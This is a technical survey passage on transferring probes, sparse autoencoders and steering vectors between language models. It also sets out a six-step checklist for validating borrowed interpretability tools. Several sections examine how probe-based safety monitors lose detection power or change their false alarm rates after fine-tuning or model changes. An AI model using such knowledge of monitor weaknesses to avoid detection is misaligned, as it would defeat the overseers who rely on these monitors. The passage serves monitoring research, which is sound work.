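Probes transferred between models better than whole SAEs did. Ordinary linear probes trained on Pythia 70M were tested on Pythia 160M activations mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification datasets, they were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia 160M itself. Transferred probes that used only a few SAE latents usually beat probes on random latents, but they did badly on programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same latents restored most of their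 accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also moved steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. These are some of the results on the 9B model, as the share of answers in the target language:

| Language | Vector from the 9B model | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

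Vectors for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the text used to fit the maps, tended to transfer better. This makes sense, because a map can't learn to translate directions that hardly vary in its training text. The native vectors barely worked for French and Italian, so a native tool's performance isn't always an upper limit on a transferred tool's.

Steering vectors for making chat models follow formatting instructions worked less well after they were moved to another model. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took the vectors from the last token of the prompt, which follows chat-template markers that the maps' training text lacked. A map meant for chats should therefore be trained on text that includes the template.

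To see which SAE latents moved well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it fired on every version, and semantic otherwise. They then measured how similarly each latent contributed to predicting the next token before and after the move. In GPT-2, structural latents moved fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to move either very well or very badly. The measure is only a correlation, and the rewriting makes the classification noisy. But the result suggests that a good average can hide the complete loss of a specific concept, and specific concepts are often what researchers want to study.

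### Moving a probe between model families

Models from different families are harder to connect. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their method, MATCHA, estimates the activations at each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. Most of the weight fell on layers at a similar relative depth, but limiting each mixture to a single layer made the estimates considerably worse, so a layer in one model may have no single counterpart in the other.

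One test of MATCHA used probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions. After the probes were moved to another model, their AUROC averaged 0.66 to 0.69, depending on whether that model was smaller, larger or similar. The same method with layers paired by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66, and separate linear regressions for each pair of layers gave about 0.60. All of these scores are too low for a dependable monitor.

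The linear regressions may have done badly because they had too little data. They were trained on one activation per layer from each of about 1,000 conversations, while activations in the largest model have 4,096 entries. Their results therefore don't show that an affine map fitted on plenty of text would fail between model families.

### Relative representations

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. One chooses a set of texts as anchors and describes each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations:

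r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a_k)]

With 300 anchor inputs, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, one to each anchor's activation, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on one model's angles can then be applied to another model's, once that model has been run on the anchors, which requires no labels.

If two models' activations differ only by a rotation and a uniform stretch, the angles between an activation and the anchors are the same in both models. A shift changes these angles. For example, an activation at (1, 1) is 45° from each of the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but adding (3, 0) to all three changes the angles to 14° and 4°.

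Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they didn't have to match layers. These are the AUROCs of their probes:

| Task | Ordinary probe, native | Anchored probe, native | Anchored probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
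| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Solution will be correct, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The moved probes needed no labels from the new model. However, Bakker and Louizos chose them by training a probe on each of several other models and picking the one that transferred best among those models, which requires labels for all of them. As with updates, AUROC understated the loss at a fixed false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the native anchored probes identified 49% of correct solutions and the moved ones identified 39%.

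Unlike maps fitted on pairs of activations, this method isn't designed to reproduce the source model's state. Probes that predicted which option a model would choose scored at least 0.98 when moved to another model, although the models didn't always choose the same options.

Some transfers failed completely. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama 3.2 3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The same happened on MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where the moved probe scored 0.524 and a probe trained on the model scored 0.787. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer on trivia tended to be worse for models that answered fewer questions correctly, but this can't explain the failure on GPT-OSS-20B, because the trivia probes transferred well to it. A user without labels from the new model would have no obvious sign of such a failure.

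### Anchors can make staleness worse

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchored probes survive fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. They trained probes to recognize unsafe XSTest prompts, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on safety data with LoRA. The numbers are changes in AUROC, in hundredths:

| Model and training examples | Ordinary probe | Anchors, six layers joined | Anchors, single layers | Six layers, anchors recomputed | Single layers, anchors recomputed |
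|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |
| 3B, 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
| 7B, 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
| 7B, 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 | −3.3 |

The anchored probes lost much less than the ordinary ones with six layers joined, but with single layers they lost more on the 7B model and also after QLoRA training.

In the third and fourth columns, the anchors' activations still came from the original model. The angles are then measured between new activations and old anchors, so rotating the new activations changes the angles and the method loses its main advantage. Recomputing the anchors on the updated model should fix this. It halved the losses of single-layer probes on the 7B model, but nearly doubled the loss of the six-layer probes on the 3B model after 512 examples.

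The six-layer anchored probes may do better more because they read more layers than because of the anchors. Each ordinary probe in this comparison read only one layer, and single-layer anchored probes didn't consistently beat them. An ordinary probe that reads all six layers would be a useful control.

### When is a new tool better?

Retraining a probe is usually better than moving the old one if the original labelled prompts are still available. Labels that describe the text stay correct when the model changes, so retraining takes one pass over the old prompts and a few seconds of fitting. A map needs a similar pass and, at best, reproduces the old probe. Maps and anchors are more useful when the labelled prompts are lost or too sensitive to share. If the labels describe the model's own behavior, such as whether it refused, the prompts need new labels based on what the new model does. In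 either case, the retrained probe needs its own test for shortcuts.

Elaborate repairs are hard to justify for an SAE on one layer of a small model. Further training makes more sense for a full set of layers. A native SAE or a crosscoder is safer than a lightly adapted dictionary for finding concepts that fine-tuning added. For a model of a different size, the stitching results suggest that it is better to start training a new SAE from the old one than to interpret the new model with the old SAE directly.

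## How should a researcher check a borrowed tool before relying on it?

The quickest checks should come first, because a wrong hook point or scale makes every later result meaningless. A tool can pass one of the six steps below and still fail the next. The steps start with comparing settings, which takes minutes, and end with testing individual latents in the new model, which can take days.

### 1. Match the settings

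A researcher can compare their own setup with the model, hook point, scaling, passage length and treatment of the first token recorded for the tool. SAELens stores the model name, hook point and passage length under `sae.cfg.metadata`. The treatment of the first token is easy to overlook. One example in the library's usage guide averages L0 (the number of active latents per token) over all tokens, and another skips the first. On the Gemma prompt whose first token activated 5,245 latents, the average is 167 with that token and 105 without it.

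The exact text that reaches the model matters too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds a default system message that Llama 3 lacked, and Qwen2.5's default message differs from Qwen2's. For these updates, Shire and Kim could not separate the effects of the new weights and the new text. Saving the token IDs of a few test prompts makes such changes easy to spot.

Matching the settings catches wrong layers, wrong model versions and passages that are too long, but not errors in the records or bugs in the user's code.

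### 2. Reproduce the published results

The next step is to run the tool on the model and kind of text it was trained on, and compare L0 and explained variance with the published values. Because these conditions match the tool's training, a large difference usually means the setup is wrong. The researcher needs both numbers because L0 alone can miss a failure. The GPT-2 SAEs that failed after 128 tokens had a normal L0, and a TopK SAE has the right L0 on any input. The researcher also has to use the same formulas and exclude the same tokens as the published evaluation.

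Small numerical differences can be harmless. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU, and the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, yet the probes' false alarm rates changed by less than 0.3% of their value. Shire and Kim also attached untrained fine-tuning adapters, which should change nothing, and confirmed that the activations stayed identical. Without this test, a researcher could mistake a bug in the adapter code for an effect of fine-tuning.

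A researcher can also run the SAE on the wrong layers on purpose, as a control. Explained variance should normally be highest at the layer the SAE was trained on, so a higher score one layer later suggests an off-by-one error. Neighboring layers are similar, so the control should also include distant ones. If the SAE scores about as well on those, the test is too insensitive to detect a wrong layer.

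Reproducing the published results shows that the setup works, but it can't reveal any problem with the new model or the new text.

### 3. Change one thing at a time

With two models and two kinds of text, there are four combinations to run. Suppose an SAE explains these shares of the variance:

| | Web text | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79% | 60% |

Switching from the base model to the fine-tuned one lowers the percentage the SAE explains by 2 points on web text, and switching from web text to chats lowers it by 6 points on the base model. If the two losses added up, the SAE would explain 73% on the fine-tuned model's chats, but it explains only 60%. Testing the fine-tuned model only on web text would therefore miss most of the problem. It is still worth starting with web text, because that test shows how much of the loss comes from the model alone.

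Averages over all tokens can mislead here. Say most tokens have a squared error of 1, and 0.2% of tokens have an error of 10,000. The average is

0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × 10,000 ≈ 21

so the SAE looks 21 times worse, although it works as well as before on 99.8% of tokens. Dropping the other 0.2% brings the average back to 1 and hides the failure. That is a mistake if those tokens are the chat markers where a researcher hopes to find refusal latents.

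Real cases can be more extreme. In the 2024 tests of base SAEs on chat models, the mean squared error on Mistral rose from 1,327 to 724,350 when it included about 0.2% of tokens that were otherwise excluded. The error on those tokens must have been about 250,000 times the error on the other tokens.

A researcher should report the median error and a very high percentile. The 99th percentile would not show a failure on 0.2% of tokens, but the 99.9th would. Separate results for the first token, the chat-template tokens and all other tokens would also show where the failure is.

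### 4. Compare with a native tool

A drop in explained variance doesn't show that a better tool is possible, because the new activations may be harder for any SAE to reconstruct. A researcher can find out by comparing the borrowed SAE with a native one that has the same L0. If no native SAE exists, a short training run may produce one good enough for the comparison. *SAEBench* tested SAEs at several points in a training run of 500 million tokens, and most of the improvement in many scores came in the first 50 million.

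If a briefly trained native SAE beats the borrowed one, the borrowed one is not the best choice. A win for the borrowed SAE is less informative, because the native SAE might have overtaken it with more training.

A researcher can check a borrowed probe by comparing it with a new probe fitted to a few hundred labelled examples from the new model, and with a method that needs no probe, such as the model's own probability for its answer. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier tests of probes that predict whether an answer is right, and found that 61% of the papers lacked strong supervised baselines and 46% lacked strong unsupervised ones.

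A native tool can share the borrowed tool's faults. If the test set has the same shortcut as the training set, a native probe and a borrowed one will both score well by relying on it.

### 5. Test probes at the threshold in use

A researcher should check both a probe's AUROC and its error rates at the threshold its users will apply. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught only 64% of positives, short of the study's 80% minimum. On a second dataset, a looser threshold caught 81% of positives but flagged 11.4% of negatives, above the 10% limit.

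Thresholds also depend on the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook style and tested them on other styles. At a fixed cutoff, accuracy was between 64% and 74% on textbook questions and between 54% and 68% on the others. The paper concludes that a change of style alters the scale of the scores but not their ranking. The ranking does hold in some conditions, but on Gemma 3 4B the AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.768 to 0.667 in the worst case. Tsatsos likewise warns that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another.

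How many labelled examples does this take? The standard error of a share p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a probe catches 85% of 200 positives, this is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. If the probe used to catch 95%, the fall is four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even if the 95% came from another sample of 200, the standard error of the difference would be only about 3 points. A fall from 95% to 92% would be too small to detect reliably with 200 examples.

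Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more examples because false alarms are rare. At a rate of 1%, 200 benign prompts produce two false alarms on average. At 2%, they produce four, and that difference could easily be chance. A probe that flags none of the 200 could still have a false alarm rate of 1.5%. With 5,000 prompts, the averages are 50 and 100, and chance variation is only about 7 to 10.

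The threshold is also uncertain. With 1,000 benign prompts, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on roughly the ten highest scores. Shire and Kim split their benign prompts at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one part and testing it on the other. In their worst case, false alarms rose 17-fold on average, and the increase ranged from 10-fold to 33-fold across the middle 95% of splits.

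These formulas assume independent examples. Duan gives a 95% interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for the share of big drops after LoRA fine-tuning, based on 720 results. But those results came from only six fine-tuning runs, so the interval is probably much too narrow to predict the share in the next run.

Testing a probe at its threshold catches shifts that AUROC misses, but only for the kinds of harmful and benign prompts in the test set.

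### 6. Reread the latents and test their effects

For an SAE, the last step is to find the text that activates each important latent in the new model and compare it with the old label. One also has to collect text that fits the label and check whether the latent fires on it, because the strongest activating examples can't show that a label is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every example that activates it, and an automated method gave that label a high score, although the latent ignores most uses of the word.

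An intervention then tests whether the latent affects the model's output. With SAELens, a user can add the reconstruction error back and set one latent to zero, so that only that latent's contribution changes. Removing random latents of similar strength shows how much any change of that size would affect the output.

Setting a latent to zero tests whether the model was using that latent's direction on the text, which steering alone can't establish. Results from either method apply only to the latents and prompts tested, so a few correct labels don't guarantee that the thousands of others are correct.

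### Shuffled labels and random models

Shuffling the labels shows how high a score can get by luck. Suppose a researcher searches 16,000 latents for the one that best separates 100 positive examples from 100 negative ones. Even if the latents were unrelated to the labels and to one another, the best AUROC on those examples would be about 0.66, or lower if most latents were usually off. Repeating the search with shuffled labels measures how high the best score gets by chance for the actual latents. But shuffling can't reveal a shortcut. If the positive examples are all longer than the negative ones, a probe that detects length will score well on the real labels and poorly on shuffled ones, as a good probe would.

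Comparison with a randomly initialized model is a harder test for interpretability scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 latents per SAE, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest model.

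The likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. The same word starts from the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat" and a labeller can describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. In the random models, latents also tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Counting the distinct tokens among a latent's top examples is therefore an easy check to add to an interpretability score.

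Heap and colleagues trained their SAE on the random model's own activations, so they didn't test a borrowed SAE, which would probably fail on a random model. Their experiment shows that an accurate label isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a control closer to a real SAE: they trained SAEs on ordinary models but kept some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and for detecting known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72). They scored about as well for changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 compared with 0.72).

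Some of these baselines are not very random. In one, each latent's direction could move up to 37° from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Still, if a borrowed SAE only matches such a baseline, that result is no evidence that its latents are the model's own features.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

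### Is added loss a fair measure?

Added loss is a reasonably fair measure if it can be compared with that of a native SAE. Loss recovered is much less fair because its baseline replaces the activations with zeros, which erases almost all the information the model has computed about the text. Even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. In the 2024 tests, the base-model SAE that failed on Gemma's chat version still recovered 25% of the loss.

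It helps to score an SAE against a milder baseline than zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* replaces each activation with an average activation, on the grounds that zeros push the model into states it never normally enters. Other recent work, such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still uses zeros, and the choice changes the score. In the first section's example, zeros raised the loss by 10, so an SAE that added 0.5 scored 95%. If average activations raised the loss by 5, the same SAE would score 90%.

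Added loss can hide changes in the model's predictions, because better predictions on some tokens can cancel worse ones on others. KL divergence from the model's normal predictions is also worth reporting, because it counts both as changes.

### What SAEBench covers

SAEBench runs eight tests on an SAE:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE in place, at a given L0 |
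| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a label where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one, two or five latents can detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether one can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether one can suppress knowledge of dangerous biology and keep other knowledge |
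| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents makes a classifier ignore a misleading cue, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes alone |

A researcher can check a borrowed SAE by running the tests on the new model with both the borrowed SAE and one trained on that model. The tests are designed to take at most one to two hours per SAE. Gupte and colleagues made this comparison for pruned Gemma 2 2B. The two SAEs had similar absorption scores, even on MLP outputs, where the borrowed SAE explained much less of the variance.

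A low score on a SAEBench test can reflect the model as well as the SAE. Several tests assume that the model represents concepts such as professions clearly, and their results on the small Pythia 160M differed substantially from those on Gemma 2 2B. The tests with known concepts also examine only a small fraction of the latents. SAEBench doesn't combine its results into one score, because the weighting would be arbitrary and users have different needs. For example, a researcher who wants to edit facts should look mainly at RAVEL.

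### How much checking is enough?

For exploration, the first two steps and a look at outlier tokens are usually enough. If the researcher treats labels as guesses, a wrong one only wastes some time.

Before publishing a claim about a new model, a researcher needs to complete all six steps, with a native comparison and the relevant controls. The researcher should also state which tokens the averages leave out. A claim about fine-tuning in general requires several fine-tuning runs.

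A live monitor needs a new check after every model update. Duan recommends one after any fine-tuning, and at least a spot check after quantization. Duan's predictor can help researchers decide which probes to test first, but it doesn't replace the tests.

Shire and Kim's check on stored benign prompts is a cheap start. It estimates how much the false alarm rate has changed from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the benign scores before and after the update:

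estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)]

where T is the threshold. A standard statistical test for any change in the scores (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) caught more of the harmful changes, but it cleared only 54% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% for the estimate.

Repaired probes need the same check. In all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first set, mapping the new activations to the old ones with ridge regression left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average rate to within 4% of its target. But Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting worked only if the benign prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

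Benign prompts can't be used to measure how many harmful ones the probe still catches, so a monitor also needs a stored set of labelled harmful prompts. Researchers should check the probe when false alarms drop as well as when they rise. The Mistral 7B Instruct update that halved the share of harmful prompts caught also cut the false alarm rate to about a twentieth of its old value.
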